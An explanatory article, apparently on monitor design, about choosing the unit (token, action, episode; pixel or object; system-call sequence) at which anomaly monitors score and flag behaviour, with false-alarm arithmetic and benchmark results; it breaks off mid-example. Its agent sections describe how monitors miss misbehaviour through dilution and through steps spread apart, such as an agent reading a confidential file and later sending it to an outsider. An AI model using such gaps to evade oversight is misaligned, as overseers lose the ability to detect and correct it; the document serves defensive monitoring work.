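# Choosing the granularity at which runtime monitors flag anomalous agent behavior

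## What a monitor can flag, and how error rates change with the unit

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, calling software tools and sending messages. It reads the results and chooses what to do next. A runtime monitor is a second program that watches the agent while it works and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. This is a form of anomaly detection, which Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009) define in *Anomaly detection* as the search for patterns in data "that do not conform to expected behavior".

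A monitor can flag a single word, a single command, a group of commands or the whole job. Flagging small units shows where the behavior went wrong and can catch it early, but the monitor makes more judgments and so has more chances to be wrong. An alarm on a large unit leaves the reader to find the fault, and the monitor can miss one bad command in a long stretch of ordinary work.

### Tokens, actions, subtasks and episodes

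*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) gives an example of normal behavior by a phone company's customer-service agent. A customer asks for several things at once, and the agent checks the roaming charges, adds international calling, upgrades the customer's wife's iPhone and transfers a business landline.

- A *token* is the word or word fragment that a language model reads or writes one at a time. The command "Check roaming charges" is only a few tokens long.
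- An *action* is one tool call, command or message by which the agent affects its environment. The run has four. Many papers say "step", which may also include the agent's reasoning and the result.
- A *subtask* is a run of consecutive actions that serve one intermediate goal. Checking the roaming charges and adding international calling form one subtask, since both prepare the phone for use abroad.
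- An *episode* is everything the agent does on one assignment, from the instruction to the stop. Many papers say "trajectory".

Advani also gives an anomalous version of the run, in which the agent takes two extra actions, searching for new applications to download and checking for scheduled tower maintenance. Both actions are normal for a phone company and are anomalous only because this customer didn't ask for anything like them, so a monitor that receives the actions without the request can't detect the anomaly.

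### What the monitor scores, reads and names

The "unit" of a monitor can mean several things, which a designer can choose separately. The *scoring unit* is the piece of behavior that the monitor scores, and the *context* is everything the monitor may read when scoring it. The *alarm unit* is the piece of behavior that the monitor flags as anomalous when it raises an alarm. The *evaluation unit* is the piece that testers count as one success or one error.

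*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor in which the scoring unit, the context and the alarm unit differ. After each action, a verifier, such as a second language model, reads the instruction and everything the agent has done and seen so far, and scores how well the episode is going. The method converts the scores so far into a measure of evidence that the episode will fail, and the monitor flags the episode when this measure first crosses a threshold. The scoring unit is therefore the action, and the context is the whole history up to that point. The alarm unit is the episode, because an alarm predicts a wrong final answer and does not identify a faulty action. The evaluation unit is also the episode, since a false alarm is a successful episode that the monitor flagged at any point.

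A monitor can raise an alarm about an episode before the episode ends. Sadhuka and colleagues tested several methods on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 30% per episode. Their own method stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while the others averaged at least 6.8.

Testers can also count errors per action. *EMBGuard* (2026) presents a safety monitor for embodied agents, which act in physical or simulated spaces. The monitor receives each proposed action with a camera image and judges whether the action is risky. Every test episode contains exactly one risky step, and the evaluation treats each step as an independent case. Precision and false-alarm figures from such a test are per action, so a reader would have to convert them before comparing them with per-episode figures.

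### From a rate per action to a rate per episode

Let *p* be the false-alarm rate per unit, meaning the share of normal units that the monitor flags, and let a normal episode contain *n* units. One unit passes without a flag with probability 1 − *p*. If the monitor's errors on different units are independent, all *n* units pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm in the episode is therefore

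1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of normal actions will flag at least one action in 39.5% of normal 50-action episodes, assuming its errors are independent.

Independence is a strong assumption. A monitor that has misread the instruction will tend to flag one action after another in the same episode, so its errors cluster. The average number of false flags per episode is still *n* × *p*, because averages add up whether or not the errors are linked. The share of episodes with a false alarm can never exceed *n* × *p*, because every such episode contains at least one false flag. Clustering pushes the share further below that bound. In 1,000 normal episodes of 50 actions, a 1% rate produces about 500 false flags. These would fall in about 395 episodes if they were independent, but in only 100 if they came in groups of five per episode.

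Suppose a company runs 1,000 episodes a day, each with 5 subtasks, 50 actions and 20,000 tokens, and will tolerate false alarms on at most 1% of normal episodes, about ten a day. Fifty actions is a realistic length. *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests from records of deployed agents, reports an average of 52.4 tool calls per session for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 22.2 for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Solving the formula for *p* gives 1 − 0.99^(1/*n*), which is about 1% divided by *n*.

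| Unit | Units per episode | Units per day | Permitted false-alarm rate per unit | Normal episodes flagged at 1% per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode | 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| Subtask | 5 | 5,000 | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| Action | 50 | 50,000 | 0.02% | 39.5% |
| Token | 20,000 | 20,000,000 | 0.00005% | practically all |

A monitor that raises an alarm on any single token can therefore wrongly flag at most one normal token in two million. The permitted rates follow from the bound *n* × *p*, so they are safe under any pattern of errors. If errors cluster, the company can allow somewhat higher rates.

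The same arithmetic applies to detection. If a bad episode contains only one bad action, the monitor must flag 90% of bad actions to catch 90% of bad episodes. If it contains five, and the monitor's misses are independent, flagging 37% of bad actions is enough. Fine units therefore work best when misbehavior repeats, though a monitor that misses one bad action will often miss similar ones.

Sadhuka and colleagues make no assumptions about dependence between scores. If any score in an episode crosses the threshold, the highest one does too, so they only need to calibrate on the highest. They run the monitor on episodes known to be successful, record the highest score in each, and set the threshold so that only the permitted share of these maxima lies above it. Each maximum already reflects any clustering in the scores. By their formula, holding false alarms to 1% of episodes with 95% confidence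 takes at least 299 successful episodes, and with fewer the procedure never raises an alarm. Future episodes must also resemble the ones used for calibration.

Their tests include a simpler rule, which flags an episode as soon as the verifier's estimated chance of success falls below the target false-alarm rate. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with a target of 40%, that rule flagged 60% of the successful episodes, while the calibrated method flagged 31%. The simple rule caught 84% of the failing episodes and the calibrated method caught 78%. On another dataset, MedQA, the simple rule stayed within its target, but nothing in the rule prevents repeated scoring from pushing the false-alarm rate above it.

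### How many alarms are correct

Even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms if the *base rate*, the share of units that really are anomalous, is very low. Suppose one episode in 1,000 is bad and the monitor catches 90% of bad episodes. On an average day the company gets 0.9 correct alarms and, at a false-alarm rate of 1% per episode, about 10 false ones. The *precision*, or share of alarms that are correct, is 0.9 / 10.9, about 8%. Catching every bad episode would raise precision only to about 9%. To make half the alarms correct, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.09% per episode, or 0.0018% per action.

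The argument comes from computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. One record in 50,000 is therefore intrusive. Even if the detector misses nothing, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 yields a precision of 66%, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 yields about 2%. Axelsson expected the security officer to start ignoring the alarms well before precision fell that low. Axelsson assumed these numbers rather than measuring them, but the conclusion depends little on their exact size. When misbehavior is rare, precision depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisited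 the argument and found that the field still had no clear idea of what a "low" false-alarm rate is.

In the 2000 journal version of *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson concedes that he "somewhat skirted the issue" of which unit to use by treating ten log records as one unit. In his example the choice hardly affects precision, because all ten records in a bad unit belong to the intrusion, so 2 bad units in 100,000 is the same proportion as 20 bad records in 1,000,000. But the choice does change the number of alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the security officer gets about 100 false alarms a day with ten-record units and about 1,000 with single records.

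Usually, only some of the actions in an agent's bad episode are bad. If a bad episode contains one bad action among fifty, the base rate is 1 in 1,000 per episode but 1 in 50,000 per action. Flagging actions instead of episodes gives the monitor fifty times as many chances to make an error, but the number of real faults stays the same.

### The unit behind a published error rate

DARPA, the research agency of the US defense department, set a false-alarm goal of 0.1% for the intrusion detectors it funded. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, a critique of the official tests of those detectors, McHugh pointed out that the agency had never specified "0.1% of what". In the agent deployment above, whether the monitor is usable depends on the unit. At 0.1% per episode, the monitor raises one false alarm a day, and nearly half of all alarms are correct. At 0.1% per action, it flags about 49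 normal episodes a day if its errors are independent, and precision drops below 2%. At 0.1% per token, it flags nearly every episode.

McHugh argues that the right denominator is the body of information on which the system based its decision. That is the packet for a detector that inspects network packets one by one, and the session for a detector that follows a whole exchange between two machines. It is unclear whether to count packets that a filter discards before the real analysis, because counting them makes the rate look lower. A monitor for agents has the same problem with trivial actions such as listing the files in a folder.

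McHugh also objects to false alarms per day, because the figure depends on the amount of traffic as well as the quality of the detector, so the same detector scores worse on a busier network. He traced the measure to speech recognition, where a military customer had reasonably wanted to know how many alarms an operator could handle. That number describes the operator rather than the detector. McHugh's denominator suits comparisons between detectors, but someone staffing a review desk needs the rate per episode, or per whatever a reviewer opens as one case, along with the number of cases.

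Credit for correct alarms depends just as much on the unit. Researchers who look for anomalies in time series, such as sensor readings, long used a scoring practice called point adjustment. If a detector flags any point in an anomalous stretch, the tester counts every point in that stretch as found. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), point adjustment raises the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of anomalies found, from 0.32 to 0.85 on the same set of predictions. By the same formula as for false alarms, a detector that flags 3% of all points at random has a 95% chance of hitting a stretch of 100 points at least once, which earns it credit for all 100. Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random scores could reach a nearly perfect F1 this way, as Lyu recounts in *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026). Lyu tested the proposed replacement metrics and found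 that a single random run doesn't inflate them, but reporting the best of several runs inflates some.

### Turning many scores into one

A monitor that scores small units but raises alarms about large ones needs an *aggregation rule*. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several rules for token scores, including the mean, the maximum, the score of the last token, and the highest mean over a sliding window.

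Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 tokens at 0.1 each and one token at 0.9, and flags anything above 0.5 as suspicious.

- The *maximum* is 0.9, and the monitor raises an alarm.
- The *mean* is 0.1008. The high score has moved it by less than a thousandth, and no practical threshold would separate this text from a harmless one.
- A *windowed count* asks how many suspicious scores fall close together, say at least three within ten tokens. Here the count is one, and there is no alarm. Host intrusion detection has long used a count of this kind, under the name of locality frame.

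Taking the maximum token score catches an anomaly that shows in only one token, such as a single harmful word, which a count of high scores would miss. But the maximum also flags the whole text when the monitor wrongly gives one token a high score. Such errors are common. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that some token monitors mainly detect keywords. They react strongly to a few technical terms, and so flag harmless texts that contain them. Requiring several high scores helps prevent these false alarms but delays detection somewhat.

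Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. One test used very long inputs. The harmful ones contained a short harmful request within a large amount of ordinary program code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The rates below are per input.

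| Aggregation rule | Harmful inputs missed | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all token scores | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Maximum of a moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Maximum of single-token scores | 0% | 43.97% |
| Highest weighted mean in a window of ten tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |

Kramár and colleagues set all the thresholds on short inputs. This hurts the maximum in particular, because a much longer input gives many more chances for one token to exceed the threshold, as the conversion formula shows. The table also does not isolate the effect of aggregation, because the probes differed in other ways. The first two rows use a simple linear probe, and the others use more elaborate ones. Another probe, which applied the maximum during training as well, missed 0.4% and flagged 7.76%. Still, the gap between the first two rows, which use the same kind of probe, is wide enough to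 leave little doubt about the effect of averaging over long inputs.

### Dilution and spreading

Coarse units typically miss short anomalies because averaging hides them, an effect called *dilution*. One action that scores 0.8 above the rest raises the mean of a 50-action episode by only 0.016. Advani encountered this problem with detectors that turned each action into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged the lists, and looked for unusual averages. None of them scored above 0.69 in F1 on runs where a language model had inserted one to three out-of-place actions, while a model that read the actions in order reached 0.92. Averaging accounts for only part of the difference, because the better model had also learned to compare the run with the customer's request. That model's F1 still fell with length, from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of eleven or more, which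 Advani attributes to compressing each run into a summary of fixed size.

A monitor can flag a coarse unit without diluting the scores of individual actions. Sadhuka and colleagues' monitor, for example, flags whole episodes but scores each action separately and never averages the scores.

Fine units have the opposite weakness, *spreading*, in which an anomaly is lost because its parts fall in different units and each part looks normal. Say the phone company lets its agent grant a $5 goodwill credit, and the agent gets stuck in a loop and grants the same customer twelve of them. Each credit is within the rules. Chandola and colleagues call this a collective anomaly, meaning a group of items that are unremarkable individually but anomalous together. No threshold on the scores of separate actions will find it, because none of those scores is high.

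In agent monitoring, the evidence of a problem often seems to be spread across several steps. *TRACE* (2026), a study of safety monitoring over long episodes, reports that its monitor mainly missed risks in the links between steps, such as when information from one step ended up at an unauthorized destination in a later one. Researchers who only observe agents face the same limit. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, the data from the company's public API consisted of individual tool calls, which covered thousands of customers but did not show how the calls combined into longer behavior. For Claude Code, Anthropic could link the requests in a session and follow the work from start to finish.

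Widening the context is an alternative to enlarging the alarm unit. A monitor that reads the earlier credits when scoring each new one can flag the third as excessive, while still scoring and flagging individual actions. Wider context can also remove false alarms. In *TRACE*, most false alarms came from security-related words in harmless commands. *TRACE* suggests checking what the user had authorized and whether the action changes anything or only reads.

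The wider context has drawbacks. The monitor must reprocess the history, or keep a summary of it, at every action. It flags the action that completes the pattern, so a reviewer has to look further back to find where the loop began. The scores within an episode also now depend on the same history, so misreading an early message can affect every later score. This makes false alarms cluster and the independence formula less accurate.

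## Road-scene anomaly segmentation: scoring pixels or whole objects

Self-driving cars interpret camera images by *semantic segmentation*, in which a neural network assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. Developers usually train these networks on a fixed list of classes, most often the 19 in Cityscapes, a dataset of European street images. A sheep or a fallen crate fits none of these classes, but the network may still assign it to one with high confidence. *Anomaly segmentation* is the task of marking such objects. A model gives each pixel an anomaly score, and every pixel above a threshold is marked as anomalous.

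The pixel is therefore the scoring unit, but a car has to avoid objects. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark that evaluates the same predictions both by pixel and by object, since a model can score well on one measure and poorly on the other.

### Why pixel scores favor large objects

The benchmark has two datasets. RoadAnomaly21 contains 100 images from the web, with 262 anomalous regions that can appear anywhere in the picture. These regions are of 26 types, such as animals and unusual vehicles. RoadObstacle21 contains 327 images with 388 obstacles on the road ahead, such as stuffed toys and tree stumps. Anomalies fill 13.8% of the pixels in RoadAnomaly21, while obstacles fill 0.12% in RoadObstacle21.

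Pixel tests measure precision and *recall*, the share of anomalous pixels that the model flags. A common summary is the AuPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold. Another is the best F1 the model reaches at any threshold.

All of these measures weight an object by its area. The anomalies in RoadAnomaly21 range from 122 to 883,319 pixels. A model that marked the largest and missed the smallest would find 99.99% of their combined pixels but only one of the two objects. This resembles dilution, except that the small anomaly is lost in the test result rather than in the monitor's score.

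Small false alarms also barely affect a pixel-level score. A thousand false regions of 500 pixels each would cover less area than that one large anomaly, but a car that braked for each of them would be useless. Small objects are no less important than large ones. A distant object covers few pixels, and Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (*OoDIS*, 2024) point out that a car must detect it at a distance to have time to react.

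### Counting connected components

To count objects, Chan and colleagues group anomalous pixels into *connected components*. Two pixels belong to the same component if a chain of neighboring anomalous pixels links them, counting diagonal pixels as neighbors. They group the true labels and the model's predictions separately, then compare the two sets of components.

The usual measure of a match is intersection over union: the area that the real and predicted regions share, divided by the area that they cover together. It works badly when one prediction covers two objects that stand close together. Chan and colleagues therefore use an adjusted version, sIoU. For a real component *k*, let *P* be all predicted components that touch *k*, and let *A* be the pixels of all other real components. Then

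sIoU(*k*) = |*k* ∩ *P*| / |(*k* ∪ *P*) − *A*|,

where the bars count pixels and the minus sign removes the pixels in *A*.

Suppose two boxes of 100 pixels each stand 10 pixels apart, and the model marks both boxes and the gap as one region of 210 pixels. Ordinary intersection over union gives each box 100/210, or 48%. The adjusted measure removes the other box from the denominator and gives 100/110, or 91%.

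For a predicted component *p*, the measure is component precision, the share of its pixels that lie on real anomalies:

precision(*p*) = |*p* ∩ *K*| / |*p*|,

where *K* is the set of all real components that touch *p*. The region over the two boxes has a precision of 200/210, or 95%.

A threshold τ turns these shares into counts. A real component is a hit (TP) if its sIoU exceeds τ and a miss (FN) otherwise. A predicted component is a false alarm (FP) if its precision is τ or less. The component F1 at that threshold is

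F1(τ) = 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP).

The benchmark's main object-level score averages F1(τ) over eleven thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75. Every real component has the same weight, whatever its size. An object that the model marks in three pieces still counts as one hit, and a piece is not a false alarm if enough of it lies on the object.

Connected components only approximate objects. A flock of sheep whose outlines touch forms one component. Nekrasov and colleagues relabeled the benchmark's images so that each animal or item counts separately, because a car planning a route around a flock needs to track each animal. With these labels, Mask2Anomaly, a method described below, had an average precision of only 4.8% on RoadAnomaly21 and 17.2% on RoadObstacle21. The matching rule is also stricter, starting at 50% overlap, so counting objects separately only partly explains the low scores.

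The same question arises with agents. The twelve goodwill credits in the phone company example could count as one anomaly or as twelve. Counting them as one is better for a reviewer who has to stop the loop, while counting each credit is better for an accountant who has to reverse the payments.

### How far the two scores differ

Chan and colleagues tested several kinds of methods. *Maximized entropy* trains the network to make uncertain predictions for objects from an unrelated image collection. *Image resynthesis* generates an image of the scene from the predicted classes and finds where it differs from the photograph. *SynBoost* adds estimates of the network's uncertainty to that comparison, and *road inpainting* repaints patches of road and compares them with the original. *Embedding density* estimates how unusual the network's internal features are compared with those from training.

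The table gives their F1 scores in percent. Misses and false regions are the counts at τ = 0.5.

| Dataset | Method | Best pixel F1 | Component F1 | Missed components | False regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | Image resynthesis | 60.5 | 12.9 | 153 of 262 | 1,225 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Maximized entropy | 77.4 | 34.5 | 115 of 262 | 421 |
| RoadObstacle21 | Road inpainting | 67.5 | 40.2 | 131 of 388 | 586 |
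| RoadObstacle21 | SynBoost | 70.1 | 40.4 | 185 of 388 | 363 |
| RoadObstacle21 | Maximized entropy | 79.6 | 54.2 | 177 of 388 | 158 |

Image resynthesis scores fairly well by pixel, but it misses more than half of the anomalies and produces about twelve false regions per image. Some of the drop from 60.5 to 12.9 comes from the overlap requirement, since a roughly placed detection counts as a miss at high values of τ. But its component F1 is only 20.7 even at τ = 0.25.

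The choice of pixel threshold explains little. Chan and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized each method's pixel F1, which might have lowered the object scores. When they varied the threshold for six methods, the component F1 rose by at most 4.1 points.

SynBoost clearly beats road inpainting on AuPRC, 70.3 to 52.6, but their component F1 scores are almost equal. Scoring objects instead of pixels explains only part of this, because their best pixel F1 scores are also close. AuPRC covers every threshold, and road inpainting does badly at thresholds low enough to catch nearly all obstacle pixels. Despite their similar component F1 scores, road inpainting misses 54 fewer obstacles and raises 223 more false alarms, so a designer who cares more about missed obstacles would prefer it.

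Embedding density is the extreme case. At τ = 0.25 it finds 243 of the 388 obstacles, almost as many as SynBoost's 255, but it also produces 10,972 false regions, about 34 per image, so only 2% of its alarms are correct.

### Discarding small detections

By default, the benchmark deletes every predicted region smaller than 500 pixels on RoadAnomaly21 or 50 pixels on RoadObstacle21 before computing these counts. Noise in pixel scores produces many specks, and component-level scoring counts each one as a full false alarm. One ensemble of several networks produced 1,528,861 false regions on the 100 images of RoadAnomaly21 without this filter and 1,511 with it.

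The next table shows the effect at τ = 0.5. Its last column gives the averaged component F1. Fishyscapes LostAndFound is an older set of 100 street images with 165 mostly small anomalies.

| Dataset and method | False regions, without → with filter | Misses, without → with filter | Component F1, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle21, SynBoost | 1,432 → 363 | 185 → 185 | 19.2 → 40.4 |
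| RoadObstacle21, road inpainting | 4,789 → 586 | 127 → 131 | 9.3 → 40.2 |
| RoadObstacle21, maximized entropy | 758 → 158 | 177 → 177 | 30.3 → 54.2 |
| Fishyscapes, SynBoost | 723 → 62 | 97 → 107 | 13.3 → 38.0 |
| Fishyscapes, maximized entropy | 1,160 → 56 | 113 → 121 | 6.9 → 30.0 |

On RoadObstacle21, the filter removes most false alarms and almost no real detections. SynBoost and road inpainting nearly tie with the filter, but SynBoost scores twice as high without it. On Fishyscapes, where the objects are smaller, the filter removes ten of SynBoost's 68 real detections.

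The filter would delete even a perfect outline of the smallest real object in RoadAnomaly21 (122 pixels) or RoadObstacle21 (18 pixels), because both are well below the cut-offs. Small objects are already the hardest to detect. Chan and colleagues found that overlap falls as objects get smaller and that many of the smallest objects go entirely unmarked.

They chose the cut-offs knowing the true object sizes, and they say so. A windowed count of suspicious tokens is the same kind of filter, but the designer of an agent monitor rarely knows in advance how short a real anomaly can be.

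### Scoring whole masks

Another way to reduce specks is to change the scoring unit. In 2023 Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, in *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation*, introduced Mask2Anomaly, which judges whole masks. A *mask* is an outline that the network proposes for one object or area, such as a car or a stretch of road. The network proposes up to 100 masks per image and classifies each one as a whole. A pixel gets a high anomaly score if no mask with a confident class covers it:

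anomaly score = 1 − max over classes of Σ (class probability of mask × mask's coverage of the pixel),

where the sum runs over all masks. The output is still one score per pixel, but neighboring pixels mostly share the same masks and so receive similar scores.

On RoadAnomaly21, Mask2Anomaly had a pixel AuPRC of 88.7, compared with 85.5 for maximized entropy, and a component F1 of 48.6, compared with 28.7. On RoadObstacle21, its component F1 was 69.8, compared with 48.5 for maximized entropy. Rai and colleagues list lower component scores for maximized entropy than the benchmark paper's main tables do, so these figures are comparable only with each other.

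Scoring masks instead of individual pixels was not enough by itself. Mask2Former, an existing mask network, reached a component F1 of only 15.3 on RoadAnomaly21 and 4.8 on RoadObstacle21. Rai and colleagues modified it to attend to the background as well as to objects, trained it on pictures with foreign objects pasted in, and set the anomaly score to zero in areas such as sky and vegetation. The last step relies on the assumption that dangerous unknowns are countable objects on or near the road. On Fishyscapes, that step cut the share of normal pixels flagged from 24.1% to 9.5% at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels.

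Coarse units can also lose detail. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extended Mask2Anomaly with CLIP, a model that relates images to text, so that the network could compare parts of an image with the names of known classes. On Fishyscapes, making this comparison only for whole masks gave a pixel AuPRC of 55.4, making it only for pixels gave 69.4, and combining both gave 69.5.

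### Recent results on the benchmark

Measured progress still depends on whether pixels or components are scored. On RoadAnomaly21, He and colleagues raised the pixel AuPRC from Mask2Anomaly's 88.7 to 95.1, but the component F1 rose only from 48.6 to 48.7. Their method mainly removes false alarms in background areas, where a large patch of sky can contain many pixels but count as one component.

A method's rank also depends on the measure. *ContMAV*, the method in *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024), ranked first on the public leaderboard by component F1, fourth by pixel AuPRC and sixth by average sIoU. Some researchers still report only pixel measures. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) does so for the benchmark's validation images.

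The choice between scoring pixels and whole objects seems to matter less on some data. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, 2025) presents a test set of still images and video clips from crowded Indian roads, with anomalies of many sizes. Its evaluations exclude anomalies smaller than 7 × 7 pixels. According to its supplement, a straight line fitted to pixel precision and component F1 explains 84% of the variation between methods on one part of the test set and 86% on the other. The suggested reason for this correlation is the variety of anomaly sizes.

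Two measures can correlate strongly and still rank the best methods differently. On the still images, with training images from the same roads, RbA has the best average pixel precision at 79.1, compared with 71.4 for UNO, but UNO leads by component F1, with 27.7 to RbA's 20.2. Part of the correlation comes from three methods that classify pixels one by one and do badly on both measures, which doesn't help rank the better methods.

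The supplement also breaks results down by anomaly size. On the still images, the pixel-based method PixOOD has a component F1 of 22.4 on the smallest anomalies and 20.3 on very large ones. The mask-based RbA, without extra training on foreign objects, scores 16.7 on the smallest and 66.7 on very large ones. The larger scoring unit helps greatly with large anomalies but hurts slightly with the smallest.

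The best published RoadAnomaly21 results listed in the supplement are 94.5 for pixel precision and 60.9 for component F1, possibly from different methods. Pixel scoring makes the task look nearly solved, even though segmenting whole objects clearly isn't.

### Setting the threshold on normal images

SegmentMeIfYouCan uses the anomalies in its test set to choose each method's threshold. A deployed monitor's threshold has to be set without them, because nobody knows in advance what the next anomaly will look like. *AUPIMO* (Bertoldo, Ameln and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure for industrial inspection that avoids this problem by counting false alarms only on normal images and using anomalous images only to measure recall.

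For each threshold, they compute the average share *x* of pixels that the model flags in normal images. They keep the thresholds for which *x* lies between *L* = 0.00001 and *U* = 0.0001. In an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, that is about 10 to 105 false pixels. For each anomalous image, they then average the recall *R* over this range:

AUPIMO = 1/ln(*U*/*L*) × ∫ *R*(*x*) d(ln *x*), from *L* to *U*.

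A score of 70% means that the model marks 70% of the image's anomalous pixels, on average, while leaving normal images almost untouched.

Bertoldo and colleagues acknowledge that counting false regions would describe a reviewer's workload better than counting false pixels, since people investigate regions. Regions take longer to compute, so the researchers checked whether they could use the false-pixel rate instead. At a rate of 0.0001, more than 90% of normal images contained at most two false regions. The false-pixel rate works as a substitute when it is that low, but their test doesn't support using it when the rate is high.

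Each image is scored separately, so failures on individual images aren't lost in an average. On photographs of zippers, older pixel and region measures put the two best models within half a percentage point of each other, but several models scored 0% on some images and 100% on others. Within one image, a large defect still counts for more than a small one, because recall is a share of pixels. This helps when labels are poor. Some of the inspection datasets contain stray single-pixel marks, and a measure that weights regions equally counts each mark as much as a real defect.

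Testers of agent monitors can similarly set the threshold on normal episodes, as Sadhuka and colleagues do, and report recall separately for each bad episode. They can then see which kinds of misbehavior the monitor misses completely.

### Anomalous spans in a sequence

For a token monitor, the counterpart of a connected component in an image is a *span*, an unbroken run of anomalous tokens. Suppose a test contains one span of 200 tokens and another of 5. The monitor flags 190 tokens of the long span and none of the short one. Token recall is 190/205, or 93%, but span recall is 50%.

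Tatbul (2018), in *Precision and Recall for Time Series*, argues that ordinary precision and recall misrepresent detectors of anomalies that last for some time, and redefines both for ranges. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) gives a version of the recall formula. The score for one real span is

α × *E* + (1 − α) × *γ* × *O*,

and the recall is the average over all spans. *E* is 1 if the detector flags any part of the span and 0 otherwise. *O* is the share of the span that it flags, with more weight on some positions if the tester wishes. The factor *γ* is 1 if the flagged part is in one piece and 1/*m* if it is in *m* pieces. The tester chooses α, between 0 and 1, to set how much finding the span at all matters compared with covering it.

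Take a loop of ten bad actions, of which the monitor flags four in a row, and let α be 0.5.

- With equal weights, the recall is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70.
- If the four flags fall into two separate pairs, it drops to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60.
- If the weights fall from 10 for the first action to 1 for the last, flagging the first four gives 0.81 and flagging the last four gives 0.59.

When every anomaly is one unit long, the formula gives ordinary recall. *Precision and Recall for Range-Based Anomaly Detection* (2018) also presents the older definitions as a special case of the new ones.

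The position weights matter because precision doesn't show whether an alarm came late. In an example from *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, one detector flags only the first point of a four-point anomaly and another flags only the last, but both have a range-based precision of 100%.

Point adjustment is also meant to reward finding an event, but it mixes units. One correct flag in an anomalous stretch of 100 points makes all 100 count as correct, while one wrong flag counts as a single error.

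In a series of 10,000 points with five anomalous stretches of 100 points each, a detector that flags 3% of all points at random flags on average 15 anomalous points and 285 normal ones, for an F1 of about 4%. Point adjustment turns the 15 correct points into about 476, because the flags hit about 95% of the stretches, and the F1 rises to about 76%. With longer stretches, even fewer random flags are enough to reach a score this high. The component measure gives no credit, since flagging 3% of a stretch is far below the lowest overlap threshold, 25%.

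### Images are complete, but episodes are not

An image is complete when the model scores it, so the only delay is computing time. The method from He and colleagues processes 6.7 images a second. An agent monitor has only the episode so far to score, so after two suspicious actions it can't determine whether the anomalous span will end there or continue for another thirty.

A minimum-size filter can measure each region of an image immediately, but in a live episode it delays alarms. A rule that requires three suspicious actions in a row can't raise an alarm until the third, and by then the agent may have done the damage. Overlap measures such as sIoU don't measure this delay. A detector that waits for the episode to finish and then marks the bad span exactly gets a perfect score, though it could not have prevented anything. Tests of live monitors therefore also need to measure timing.

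Connected components also depend on adjacency. The visible parts of an object usually touch, but the parts of an agent's misbehavior may be far apart. An agent might read a confidential file in its fifth action and send the contents to an outsider in its fortieth, with ordinary work in between. Grouping by adjacency would produce two anomalies, or none if each action looked normal. To join the two actions, the monitor needs a record of what connects them, such as the file they both used.

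## Host intrusion detection: from system calls to provenance graphs

Host intrusion detection looks for break-ins on a single computer using records of what its programs do. Monitors score a program while it is still running, and some programs run for months. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried scoring units that range from a few operating-system requests to a graph of everything that happened on a machine.

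### Normal behavior as a set of short sequences

A program has to go through the operating system to open a file or send data over a network. Each request it makes is a *system call*, with a name such as open, read or write. A program's system calls are roughly equivalent to an agent's actions.

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, proposed defining a program's normal behavior by the short sequences of system calls it makes. A complete run will probably order its calls in a way nobody has recorded before, but the order within short stretches varies little. They recorded sendmail, a Unix mail program, as it handled 112 test messages. It made over 1.5 million system calls, but the database of normal behavior, built with a window of six calls, had only about 1,500 entries.

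Forrest and colleagues ignored the arguments of each system call, such as the name of the file to open. They monitored only privileged programs, which can change parts of the system that ordinary users can't. These programs do a limited range of things, so their normal behavior is easier to learn than a person's.

A monitor can score a run by counting the system-call sequences that are missing from its database of normal behavior, either as a number or as a percentage of the whole run. *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) points out that a threshold on the number depends on the length of the run, which has no limit for a program that never stops. A percentage has the opposite problem, since a long run dilutes a short attack. The unfamiliar sequences in the paper's recorded attacks came in bursts, so a monitor could instead look for many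 of them close together.

### The stide algorithm on a toy trace

Stide, short for "sequence time-delay embedding", looks for such bursts. Suppose a program copies files by opening a file, alternating between reading and writing, and closing the file at the end. One normal run has ten calls:

open, read, write, read, write, read, write, read, write, close.

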